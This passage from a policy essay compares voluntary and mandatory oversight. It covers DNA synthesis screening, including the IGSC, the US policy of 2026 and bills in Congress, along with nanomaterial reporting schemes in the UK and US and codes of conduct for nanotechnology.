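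A provider that screens carefully may also lose business. IFP argues that this becomes more likely as margins shrink, because rivals can avoid the expense and delay by screening less. That is plausible, and it helps to explain why one provider's article in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, called for consequences for companies that ignore the standards. But IFP gives no figures for lost orders, and some buyers want a provider that screens. At least one German provider bought a premium screening tool because its customers could qualify for American research grants only if their supplier screened.

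In Kane and Parker's interviews, three members with their own screening databases said screening was not too costly. Most of the other established members noticed the cost, often in staff time, but many thought it reasonable compared with the cost of making something dangerous. Seven organisations passed at least some of the expense of screening or export paperwork on to customers. These answers suggest that established members are less tempted to free-ride than the theory predicts. They are weak evidence about small, low-margin companies, which had the most to gain by not screening and were less likely to be in the sample.

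### Whether partial coverage protects anyone

On one view, a single careless provider undoes the work of all the others. Berman calls this a weakest-link problem and applies it to countries, since a buyer can order across borders. EBRC similarly argues that the hours a company's staff spend investigating a suspicious order may be wasted if the buyer can get the same DNA from a provider that does not check.

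IFP disagrees. It worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, on a model that follows one person trying to buy dangerous DNA through a series of steps, each with its own probability. The person may give up for fear of being caught, or be stopped by police, before placing an order. Otherwise, the person chooses a provider and succeeds if that provider does not screen or if its screening fails. If the provider blocks the order, it may also report it, and the person can try again unless arrested or discouraged.

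In this model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent barely reduces risk, which begins to fall quickly only once coverage passes 50 to 60 per cent. IFP sets a target of 80 per cent of companies, while accepting that this exact figure is not a threshold. The IGSC's 80 per cent is a share of capacity, so it does not meet the target. The consortium's share of companies would put it at the low end of the curve, though actual coverage is somewhat higher to the extent that non-members also screen.

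A simplified example with invented numbers shows where the two views differ. If a person picks providers at random, and screening, where it exists, catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, then at 80 per cent coverage each order has a 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, chance of being blocked and a 28 per cent chance of success. If *q* is the chance of success on one attempt and *s* is the chance that a refusal ends the effort, through arrest or discouragement, the chance of eventual success over repeated attempts is *q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*).

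| Providers that screen | Chance of eventual success if refusals never end the effort | If half of refusals end it | If every refusal ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 55% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 28% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 10% |

If a refusal has no consequences, the weakest-link view is right and even universal screening only delays a patient buyer. If half of refusals end the effort, each further increase in coverage does more good than the last. The table has no sudden bend at 50 or 60 per cent. The IFP model also varies deterrence and the likelihood of arrest, which may explain its sharper curve. However, the published essay does not list the probabilities used, so readers cannot tell how much the result depends on them.

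IFP's curve covers only gene-length DNA bought by mail order, although IFP says the same model applies to other routes, such as oligonucleotides. The result depends on three conditions that the IGSC's record does not clearly meet. First, screening has to work when a provider does it, and IFP wants 90 per cent of providers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Second, refusals have to carry some risk for the buyer, yet few of the companies in the interview study had a clear procedure for telling the police. Third, the buyer must not know which providers screen. A buyer who knew this would go straight to one that does not, and the chance of success would be close to 100 per cent in every row of the table except the last, where every provider screens.

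IFP uses LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars, to illustrate the value of uncertainty. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. The comparison supports the general idea of deterrence but fits the model poorly, because in the model such low coverage would have almost no effect. A professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter that the police can follow, whereas someone buying DNA for an attack may need to succeed only once.

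A voluntary consortium has particular trouble keeping buyers uncertain about which providers screen, because a public membership list is part of what it offers. Careful customers use the list to find a provider that screens, and their orders help pay for the screening. IFP warns that the same list shows buyers who want to evade screening which companies to avoid. Keeping the list secret would preserve the uncertainty, but members would lose the business it brings them. IFP instead wants governments to require every provider in a country to screen, so that buyers would have to assume any provider might screen their order.

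## How gene synthesis screening moved from voluntary guidance towards law

On 5 November 2026, nearly seventeen years after the IGSC announced its first protocol, the White House told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The policy does not cover other buyers, and IFP wants a broader rule that would require every provider to screen.

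### Whether the private standard moved faster

Most of the dates below come from Epstein and colleagues.

| Year | IGSC protocol | US government |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | First version | Draft guidance |
| 2010 | – | Voluntary guidance |
| 2017 | Version 2 | – |
| 2018 | – | Review of the guidance starts, then lapses |
| 2020 | Version 2.1 | Review restarts |
| 2023 | – | Revised voluntary guidance |
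| 2024 | Version 3 | Screening becomes a condition of federal research funding, from April 2025 |
| 2025 | – | Executive order in May calls for a replacement |
| 2026 | – | National policy, with full force in October 2027 |

The consortium replaced its first protocol after eight years and its second after seven, while the government took thirteen years to revise its guidance. The consortium's 2017 protocol also called for yearly updates to the shared database of regulated pathogens, so the list of sequences could change without a change to the written rules.

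By 2023, however, the federal standard was stricter than the IGSC's. The government's revised guidance lowered the recommended minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, to 50. The guidance also covered RNA, single-stranded DNA, and dangerous sequences from organisms not on any official list. That autumn, the IGSC protocol still set the minimum at 200. The IGSC released version 3 in September 2024, partly to align the protocol with the new federal documents.

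The consortium could have adopted a shorter screening limit before the government acted. When the health department asked for comments in 2020, respondents broadly agreed on a limit of 40 to 50 nucleotides. Shorter limits tend to produce more false alarms, and the members that kept to 200 nucleotides may have been unwilling to pay for investigating those alarms before their competitors had to.

### The first funding condition

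In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI directed agencies to make screening a condition of research grants, as federal advisers had recommended in 2006. The resulting framework, which ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* dates to 29 April 2024, required grant holders to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from companies that followed the framework.

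A company qualified by declaring that it complied. Brookhaven National Laboratory's contract terms, for instance, allowed suppliers to do this on their websites. The framework kept the 200-nucleotide limit at first, with changes due on 13 October 2026 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Biden's order had also directed NIST, the US standards institute, to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests. Neither had done so when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

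The condition was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, a new executive order called for a tougher version by August and a strategy by November to cover buyers without federal money. Epstein and colleagues write that this order rescinded the 2024 framework, but ASPR said on its page only that agencies would "revise or replace" it. In January 2026, AEI still described screening as compulsory for suppliers to federally funded researchers. During eighteen months of confusion, some researchers thought the voluntary 2023 guidance applied again, while others believed it had ended with the framework.

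### How the November 2026 policy works

Once the policy is in full force, a university laboratory with federal life sciences funding will have to choose its DNA supplier from a public list. The health department will keep the list with the agriculture department, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to qualify:

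1. It sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that NIST has verified. NIST writes the standards and maintains both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for recognising them.
2. It verifies the customer.
3. It reports any concern it cannot resolve. The screener separately reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.
4. It keeps records for at least eight years.

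NIST will also run red-team tests on screeners and suppliers. This is the largest change, because the IGSC tests its members only when they join and the 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own declarations. Kane and Parker found in 2023 that few companies had a clear procedure for contacting the police, and direct reports from screeners should also help with this weakness.

Benchtop synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. The requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, raised the problem of the many older ones, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science magazine's coverage. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require them to.

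The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. A grant holder who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Universities therefore have good reason to check their own laboratories' orders, which the IGSC had no power to require.

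The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, and NIST may struggle to meet that schedule. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomed the policy, doubted that the money would come in time. If NIST verifies screeners late, the government will have to postpone the deadline or leave researchers with few approved suppliers.

A determined buyer might also get round the 50-nucleotide limit by ordering many short fragments from different companies and joining them, as Esvelt warned. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call the policy a big step but report that new methods of assembling genomes from short pieces have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself. Sentinel Bio, where they work, is now funding ways to screen ever shorter fragments.

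### Buyers without federal money

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI found no mechanism to ensure that they do.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA and that federal money pays for an estimated 75 per cent of American life sciences research. If federally funded researchers also made 75 per cent of American purchases, the policy would directly cover roughly 23 to 30 per cent of world purchases. The true share is probably lower, because drug companies are among the main buyers.

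The indirect effect could be larger. A supplier that wants federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen all its customers, and foreign suppliers that sell to American universities face the same choice. In a 2015 study, the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, expected a funding condition to be a strong incentive because federal grantees made up so much of the American market.

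This incentive is weakest for suppliers with only private customers, which have little reason to pay for screening. These suppliers may also pose the greatest danger, because someone planning an attack does not need a federal grant and can buy from them. The public list of approved suppliers has the same drawback as the IGSC's membership list, since it shows an attacker which companies to avoid.

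### Why providers want a law

Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, called the IGSC's arrangement "largely an honor system" in an article in The Scientist. Like IFP, he worries that a competitor can win a sale by skipping screening, and he wants audits and penalties to prevent this. He thinks a rule without them would be little better than voluntary guidance.

A legal penalty could wipe out the 8.5 per order that a firm in the invented example gained when it stopped screening. A company that already screens would also pay little extra under a mandate, while its less careful rivals would pay the full cost for the first time.

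Providers have another reason to want official rules. Almost all the DNA companies and scientists AEI's researchers interviewed said the biggest burden of screening was not knowing how much was enough. Companies did not know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and customers could not predict which orders a company would question.

On 3 June 2026 a broad coalition asked Congress to make screening and record keeping compulsory. In their letter, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the signatories argued that records would let investigators trace a threat even if no single order had looked suspicious. According to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which organised the letter with IFP, the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI,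 and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The AI executives were asking for a rule that would bind another industry, so their signatures are weaker evidence of willingness to accept regulation than those of the DNA companies.

Mehta and Hopkins see a risk in this support, because large companies can comply more easily and regulation may therefore protect them from smaller competitors. AEI's paper, which argues for a mandate, counters that about four companies already dominate the bulk market because they can make DNA cheaply at scale. Smaller firms mostly sell long or difficult sequences, and screening is a minor part of their production cost. Free software lowers the cost of screening further, and regulators could accept simpler paperwork from a start-up that works closely with each customer.

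That argument is persuasive for specialists, but it doesn't account for small companies that sell ordinary genes at a low price and must still pay staff to review matches. Large firms also have an advantage in writing the rules, because small companies cannot vote in the IGSC. A small company could still lose university customers under those rules, because a 2022 California law directed the state's public universities to consider the consortium's criteria when choosing suppliers.

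### Bills in Congress and proposals elsewhere

A law could cover private buyers and would be harder for a new president to undo. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned of "policy whiplash" between administrations, which companies had just experienced.

| Measure | Main provision | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, US Senate | Screening by all providers selling to US customers | Introduced January 2026; not law by 12 November 2026 |
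| H.R. 10197, US House | Bipartisan screening bill | Not law by 12 November 2026 |
| AB 1864, California | Screening requirements within the state | Introduced February 2026; still a bill when Gammack wrote, after the June letter |
| EU Biotech Act | Screening by all sellers and manufacturers in the EU, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue | Proposed December 2025; Mehta and Hopkins expected adoption in 2027 |
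| UK screening guidance | Voluntary checks on orders and customers | Published October 2024 |
| Gene Technology Bill, New Zealand | Compulsory screening, with details left to regulators | Stalled in early 2026 over its provisions on genetic modification |

S. 3741, a bill from Republican senator Tom Cotton and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, would also set up audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The Department of Commerce would draw up the list of sequences of concern.

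NTI wants the sponsors to merge the Senate and House bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. The current Congress ends in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, so NTI evidently does not expect a bill to pass before then. Its plan would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to write binding rules. Even on that timetable, federal requirements would probably not cover private buyers until 2028.

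### Whether the consortium delayed the law or prepared it

The argument that voluntary screening delayed legislation rests mostly on the years after 2010. Officials had based their voluntary guidance on existing industry protocols, and a 2015 Venter Institute report found that most companies were following it. The report also recommended a funding condition, but widespread voluntary compliance made action seem less urgent. No serious federal review began until 2018, and that one lapsed. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and eighteen in the four years from 2022, although their count includes letters, reports and bills that never passed. This pattern fits the experiments described earlier, in which voluntary programmes reduced people's support for strict rules.

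Parts of the wider industry also resisted a mandate. In 2021 a Maryland bill would have required providers to obtain state certification or pay up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, opposed it, arguing in part that the matter needed federal regulation. The sponsors withdrew the bill, and no federal requirement existed at the time. Gammack too prefers a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. That position is reasonable, but it leaves companies unregulated while Congress does nothing.

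Still, the timing alone doesn't show that the consortium caused the delay. Officials had their own reasons for choosing voluntary guidance, including fear of harming American companies and disagreement over which sequences were dangerous. The IGSC itself suggested in 2010 that governments tie public money to screening. The eighteen-month gap after May 2025 followed a change of president, when leading providers were asking for rules. China allows a rough check on whether self-regulation delays law. Most of its leading suppliers had endorsed neither industry standard in 2009, so its government had less of an excuse to wait for self-regulation to work, yet Mehta and Hopkins report that China still has no national screening policy.

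Some of the consortium's rules reappear in government documents, which is firmer evidence that it prepared the law. The 2017 protocol reserved DNA from regulated pathogens for "bona fide" institutions, and the 2023 guidance adopted the term as a test for buyers of sequences of concern. The new policy's eight-year minimum for keeping records matches the consortium's rule, whereas the 2024 framework required only three years. The 2010 guidance had also recommended eight, so the figure may not have come from the consortium. Members had also shown over many years that a company could check orders and customers and stay in business, which made it harder to argue that a mandate was impractical.

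The consortium did much less to prepare for enforcement. Its working group on test sequences published a plan in 2024 and later became the separate Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which had issued no test sets or standards by June 2026. NIST now has less than a year to set up a working verification system. On this evidence, the consortium supplied much of the content of the eventual rules. If it also delayed them, the delay was probably greatest between 2010 and 2018, when its members' good conduct made a mandate seem unnecessary and nobody regularly tested that conduct.

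## Voluntary reporting of nanomaterials in Britain and the United States

Gene synthesis companies wrote their own screening rules, but the British and American governments designed the voluntary reporting schemes for nanomaterials. The governments invited companies to join, and very few did.

Engineered nanomaterials are manufactured substances with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, compared with at least 80,000 nanometres for the width of a human hair. EPA's *Fact Sheet* explains that a substance at this scale may be stronger, lighter or more reactive than it is in a larger form. Companies used nanomaterials in sunscreens, paints and electronics, but the properties that made them useful could also make them hazardous. Carbon nanotubes, for instance, physically resemble asbestos fibres.

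In the mid-2000s, regulators did not know which nanomaterials companies were selling, in what quantities, or what precautions they were taking. Most of these materials had reached the market only in the previous few years, and many of the methods needed to measure them did not yet exist. American law also identified a chemical by its molecular structure, so a company could sell a nanoscale version of a chemical already on the official inventory without notifying regulators.

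### The British scheme

Britain's environment department, Defra, opened its Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006 as a two-year trial. Defra (2006) invited manufacturers, importers, users, universities and waste companies to submit the data they already held. It wanted information on "free" nanomaterials, meaning those not locked inside a solid, because people and wildlife were more likely to come into contact with them. The form was long, but Defra did not expect anyone to complete every field and did not ask for new animal tests. It promised to keep the data confidential unless the owner agreed to release them.

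Some of those Defra consulted wanted reporting to be compulsory from the start, to get a representative sample of companies. Defra replied that it did not have enough evidence to justify compulsion. But the voluntary scheme was one of its main ways of gathering that evidence, so if companies ignored it, Defra would still be unable to justify compulsion.

Bergeson (2007), in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, counted six submissions by April 2007, four from companies and two from academics. The total reached nine later that year. According to Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, it was still nine in May 2008, when Defra was about to start telephoning companies and offering visits to help with the paperwork.

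The British scheme received 13 submissions in total, according to the UK Government (2009). That was fewer than the 15 replies that companies and trade associations had sent to the consultation on the scheme.

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, then recommended compulsory reporting. In June 2009 the government instead proposed a revised version of the scheme, without deciding whether to make it compulsory. Ministers would reconsider a mandate if the new version was voluntary and industry did not respond. This threat was weak because companies had just ignored the first scheme without consequence.

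### The American programme

EPA launched its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program on 28 January 2008, two years and seven months after its first public meeting on the idea. The programme had two tiers, which EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008) sets out:

- In the basic programme, companies would report what they already knew about each material within six months, including its properties, hazards, uses, likely exposures and safety precautions.
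- In the in-depth programme, companies would sponsor new tests on a few representative materials, following a plan agreed with EPA.

EPA estimated that a basic response would take about 154 hours of work and an in-depth one 2,500. It based these estimates on 240 basic responses and 15 in-depth ones. WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data*, a law firm's briefing for industry, reported that EPA expected 25 to 50 per cent of about 600 firms, or 150 to 300, to take part.

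By the July deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had submitted data. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) put the number at 29 by 8 December 2008, about 5 per cent of the 600. Seven more had promised submissions, but even 36 would have been less than a quarter of the lowest forecast. Four companies had agreed to join the in-depth programme. All four worked with carbon nanotubes or a carbon nanoparticle, and none was among the large chemical manufacturers that had joined the basic programme.

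EPA's forecast of participation had weak support. A commenter had called the estimate too high, but EPA (2007) kept it because the commenter offered no alternative figure. EPA admitted that it had started from market information on all nanotechnology firms and might have overestimated. Lack of publicity does not explain the low turnout, since EPA had directly approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations.

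The 29 submitters reported 123 materials. EPA compared the submissions with a database of nanomaterial suppliers and an inventory of consumer products, and concluded that companies had left unreported about 90 per cent of the materials likely to be on the market. This figure is rough because nobody had verified the entries in either source, and the supplier database mixed commercial materials with those sold only for research.

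Coverage looks better when counted by underlying chemical, because one chemical can be the basis of many nanomaterials. The submissions included 28 (31 per cent) of the 91 chemicals that EPA thought were in commercial use at the nanoscale. Submissions described commercial production for only 15 of the 28, and the rest were research materials. According to EPA's list of participants, a single supplier, Strem Chemicals, reported about half of all the materials.

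Participants could have accounted for much more than 5 per cent of production by volume, because they included BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric. EPA gave no figure for their share.

Compliance was even harder to judge, because EPA could not tell whether a participant had reported all its nanomaterials or only some. Most submissions described a material's properties and uses, but very few included studies of its toxicity or of what happened to it in the environment. Some companies may have withheld such studies, but many probably had none, and the in-depth programme was supposed to fill that gap.

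### Why companies stayed out

British companies told Defra that they were unsure what the scheme covered, lacked staff time and worried about confidentiality. A submission could reveal to a competitor what a company was making and how it planned to use it. Confidentiality concerns cannot be the whole explanation, because both governments offered to protect commercial secrets and many American participants accepted the offer.

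American companies also faced a legal risk. The law firm WilmerHale warned that a submission might reveal that a company had broken the law. Companies had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, so if EPA decided that a nanomaterial already in production was new, a company that had not given notice could face heavy fines or an order to stop production. EPA had refused requests to be lenient towards companies that exposed their own violations by taking part, so WilmerHale advised companies to audit themselves before submitting anything.

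The warning was sound. In its interim report, EPA said one of the programme's successes was helping the agency find several companies that needed to file notices for carbon nanotubes and similar materials. Companies that also needed to file but had stayed out of the programme were less likely to attract EPA's attention.

The rewards were small. EPA offered to name participants on its website and give them feedback on their safety practices, but it would not exempt them from any later reporting rule. WilmerHale thought customters might come to expect suppliers to participate, as they expect some quality certificates. However, the programme was due to end after two years, which left little time for that expectation to develop.

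A company that stayed out faced no individual penalty. WilmerHale's main argument for joining was that a poor response might lead EPA to make reporting compulsory. But such a rule would apply to participants too, and one more submission would hardly change the chance of it. In the invented example of ten firms, each firm got back a tenth of the benefit it created. With 600 equal firms, the share would be one six-hundredth, making free-riding even more tempting. WilmerHale nevertheless thought the industry was small enough to leave "little room" for free-riding.

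The threat of a rule would have carried more weight if EPA had begun to write one. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, had sat on the committee that advised EPA. He complained in *Nano Confessions* that this diverse group had urged the agency in 2005 to develop compulsory reporting alongside the voluntary programme and to limit the basic tier to six months. EPA's launch notice partly supports his account. It mentions a comment that the committee had recommended using the agency's compulsory powers to complement any voluntary scheme, but EPA said only that it would keep those powers under consideration.

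### EPA's verdict and its critics

EPA concluded in January 2009 that the programme "can be considered successful". The agency had learned how companies used nanomaterials and what precautions they took, and believed it could not otherwise have gathered so much information in under a year. The submissions also covered 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had chosen for international testing. The Nanotechnology Industries Association later repeated EPA's conclusion in its list of reporting schemes.

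Industry's broader defence, as WilmerHale put it, was that existing chemical laws already applied to nanomaterials and that regulators needed better information before writing special rules. That is a good reason to collect data, but the case for relying on voluntary reporting weakened once EPA found that companies had not reported about nine tenths of the materials.

The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) accused EPA of having "squandered precious time". Denison calculated that the submissions covered 123 of more than 1,800 commercial nanomaterials, or about 7 per cent. The group also objected that companies had kept much of what they submitted from the public by claiming confidentiality.

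EPA and its critics largely agreed on the numbers, but EPA compared them with having almost no information, while the critics compared them with what a regulator would need to judge safety. The critics have the better case, partly because EPA's own advisory committee had named the participation rate first among its tests of success. EPA itself wrote that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials" and began to consider compulsory reporting and testing.

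### The move to compulsory reporting

In 2010 EPA intended to issue new rules on certain nanomaterials by the end of that year, according to Technology Law Source's *GAO Provides Recommendations Regarding EPA's Effort to Regulate Nanomaterials* (2010), which quotes Congress's audit office. EPA finished its reporting rule in January 2017, six years late. The rule took effect that August and gave companies a year to report the materials they had recently made or processed, so the last reports were due more than ten years after the voluntary programme began.

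The voluntary programme can explain only part of the delay. It was due to end in January 2010, and EPA then took another seven years to produce a final rule. If the agency had started work on a rule when its advisers reported in November 2005, and had taken the same seven years, it would have finished in late 2012. On that assumption, trying the voluntary route first delayed the rule by about four years. It also gave EPA its first submissions about nine years before compulsory reporting took effect, although from only a small part of the industry.

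Other governments moved towards compulsory reporting sooner than the United States. Canada was planning a compulsory survey by January 2009, while the American voluntary programme was still running. France has required companies to declare nanomaterials every year since 2013, more than four years before the American rule took effect, and Denmark and Belgium later set up compulsory registers too. France's yearly declarations are better suited to tracking the market than the American rule, which requires only one report for each material.

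EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, a 2024 filing on the American rule's paperwork, suggests that the rule does not bring in far more submissions than the voluntary programme did.

| Scheme | Period counted | Legal duty to report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British reporting scheme | From September 2006 to its final count | No | 13 submissions |
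| US stewardship programme | January to December 2008 | No | 29 submitters, 123 materials |
| US reporting rule | From 2017 to the 2024 filing | Yes | 37 companies; 27 reports in the three years to August 2023 |
| US notices for new chemicals | From January 2005 to the 2024 filing | Yes | More than 275 nanomaterials |

The legal duty drew only eight more submitters than the voluntary request, over a much longer period. Exemptions partly explain the small increase. A company does not have to report a material again if it has filed a new-chemical notice for it since 2005, and some small businesses are exempt. Other companies may be breaking the rule, since compliance depends on someone checking.

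There may also have been far fewer companies with something to report than the 600 EPA assumed in 2008. If the true number is close to 37, the voluntary programme reached a much larger share of them than 5 per cent. The exemptions make this impossible to confirm, but they don't support the figure of 600 either.

The notices for new chemicals produced the most information, though over nearly two decades. A company must file one before it starts commercial manufacture, and EPA can then limit how the material is used, require protective equipment or order tests. The 2017 rule has the same limitation as the basic tier of the voluntary programme. Companies have to report only what they already know or can reasonably find out, so a company that has never tested its material for toxicity can comply without testing it.

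## Codes of conduct for nanotechnology

The reporting schemes covered information that companies already had. Several more ambitious codes of conduct from the same years called for organisations to assess the risks of their nanomaterials, act on the results and account for their decisions. Of the three most prominent codes, one came from a company working with a campaign group, one from a British partnership of scientists, investors and industry, and one from the European Commission. None of the three ever had a working system of outside checks.

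### The Nano Risk Framework

In September 2005 the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense, now the Environmental Defense Fund, began to develop a method for judging the risks of a nanomaterial over its whole life, from raw materials to disposal. The Environmental Defense Fund intended it for companies of any size, regulators and universities. The two partners published the Nano Risk Framework on 21 June 2007. It has six steps:

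1. Describe the material and its intended use.
2. Profile its properties, hazards and likely exposures at each stage of its life.
3. Evaluate the risks.
4. Assess the ways of managing them.
5. Decide whether to go ahead, record the reasons and act on the decision.
6. Review the decision as new information arrives.

A user who lacked data was supposed to make a cautious assumption or run a new test. This went further than the British reporting scheme or the basic tier of the American one.

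DuPont tried the framework on three materials: a titanium dioxide additive for plastics, carbon nanotubes, and iron particles for cleaning up polluted groundwater. The partners later translated it into Mandarin, French and Spanish. In the Environmental Defense Fund's announcement of the translations, a DuPont director spoke of growing interest and expected wider use, but interest in a free document is poor evidence of adoption. Other users are hard to identify because anyone could download the framework and use it without telling the partners, and no public register shows which companies used it or whether they completed all six steps.

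Twenty organisations had already rejected the draft in the Civil Society-Labor Coalition's *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (2007), which appeared ten weeks before the final version. The signatories included the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the United Steelworkers, Greenpeace and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They objected to a company and its ally drafting what might become public policy, and argued that industry had often used voluntary rules to delay or weaken binding ones. They had refused to take part even as sceptics, because they expected the company and its ally to use their participation to make the framework look legitimate.

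The letter contained no criticism of any of the six steps and no examples of voluntary rules that had caused delay. The signatories' worry about delay was reasonable, given how long the American reporting rule later took, but there is little sign that this framework held regulation back. Environmental Defense later attacked EPA's voluntary reporting programme for wasting time, which suggests it was not trying to keep regulators away. The boycott also removed a possible source of pressure for outside checks, since unions represented some of the workers most likely to handle nanomaterials.

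### The Responsible Nano Code

The British code had broader backing from the start. The Royal Society's *’Responsible NanoCode’ for business to be developed* (2007) announced the project on 23 July 2007. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, partnered with the fund manager Insight Investment, the Nanotechnology Industries Association and the Nanotechnology Knowledge Transfer Network. The working group included eight companies, among them BASF, Unilever, Johnson & Johnson and the supermarket chain Tesco. It also included academics, the trade union Amicus, the consumer group Which? and the development charity Practical Action. Greenpeace, which had signed the letter against DuPont's framework, joined later, according to SocietyInside's *The Responsible Nano Code (2007)*.

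The group agreed on seven principles in May 2008. An organisation that adopted the code would:

- make its board or a senior executive accountable for its work with nanotechnology;
- identify the people affected by that work and respond to their views;
- protect workers who handle nanomaterials;
- assess and minimise risks to the public and the environment;
- consider wider social and ethical effects;
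- encourage its business partners to adopt the code;
- report regularly on how it was carrying out the code.

These principles describe how to manage a company, not how safe its products must be. A 2010 article in the trade magazine Labmate, by people involved in the project, explains that the code was never meant to be an auditable standard. It set no levels of performance and gave no guidance on measurement. Companies would instead "comply or explain", stating publicly either how they followed each principle or why they did not. The wording also softened, from what each organisation "shall" do in the version printed in Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology accountability* (2008) to what it "should" do in the Labmate article.

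The Royal Academy of Engineering had identified the code's main weakness while it was still in draft. The code carried no penalties, so it would influence companies only if failing to comply put them at a disadvantage, which required some way of judging who had complied.

The working group planned for a subgroup led by Insight Investment to turn the principles into detailed criteria by September 2008, and for an independent panel to use them to assess a group of organisations in 2009. That group might include companies that had not adopted the code. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would have been valuable, because the evidence on the gene synthesis consortium lacks such a comparison. An investor was a sensible choice to lead the work, since fund managers can press a company to explain a poor score.

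Cranfield University won the contract but got only as far as a pilot study. Its researchers interviewed companies and academics face to face, partly to test the questionnaire. The Labmate article calls the pilot "limited in scope" and quotes an executive who said it had helped the company focus on best practice. It describes the industry's acceptance of the code as encouraging, but doesn't give scores or the number of adopters. Staff from Cranfield, Insight Investment and the Nanotechnology Industries Association helped write the article, so they were assessing their own project.

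Hilary Sutcliffe initiated and ran the code. Her organisation, SocietyInside, says more bluntly that Cranfield could not get any funding to take it forward and that she carried on alone. Some companies, including Unilever and AstraZeneca, helped pay for later consultations, but nobody funded the work on a larger scale. The first gene synthesis consortium had faded for a similar reason.

The only documented adopter is the Nanotechnology Industries Association, which had helped create the code. In a later presentation, Sutcliffe said that there was no infrastructure to promote it to anyone else because of a lack of money. The association's adoption might have committed its member companies too, but only loosely. Its membership agreement requires members to use "reasonable endeavours" to carry out the association's initiatives and allows the board to expel a member that frustrates the association's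 aims, but it does not mention the code or provide for inspections. The eight companies in the working group may also have followed the principles, but nobody published evidence either way.

A House of Lords committee recommended that the British government support voluntary codes for nanotechnology and asked that they be effectively monitored. The Labmate article presents this as an endorsement of the code, which lacked effective monitoring. The code's most lasting effect was on vocabulary. Sutcliffe reworked its principles into a general set for responsible innovation, and SocietyInside reports that they have since featured in discussions of synthetic biology, robotics and AI.

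### The European Commission's code

The European Commission originally wanted an international instrument for responsible nanotechnology research. No consensus emerged, according to Nanowerk (2013), leaving only a voluntary European code. The code appeared as an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 7 February 2008 on a code of conduct* (2008). It covered all research, from basic science to technology development, but not the manufacture or sale of products, so it is a weaker parallel to an industry consortium than the other two codes.

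The Commission had consulted the public on three principles and ended up with seven: meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. "Meaning" required research to be comprehensible to the public and in its interest. Some of the detailed guidelines were much more concrete. Funding bodies were to ask for a risk assessment with every research proposal. Until long-term safety studies were available, researchers were to avoid work that put nano-objects into the human body, food, toys or cosmetics. One critic later warned that applying this guideline strictly would halt some research in nanomedicine.

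On paper, the code also provided for better follow-up than its British counterpart. National governments were to report every year on what they had done, and the Commission was to monitor the code and revise it every two years. Governments could also make the principles a criterion for research funding, as the United States later did with DNA screening. But the Commission left the criteria for measuring compliance to be agreed later.

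#### The dispute over accountability

The seventh principle said that researchers and their organisations should "remain accountable" for the effects of their work on "present and future generations". In German and French, the word for accountability comes close to meaning legal liability. In *Responsibilisation phenomena*, Ruggiu (2014) compared the three consultations on the code and found that some respondents in 2007 had already asked the Commission to clarify the point.

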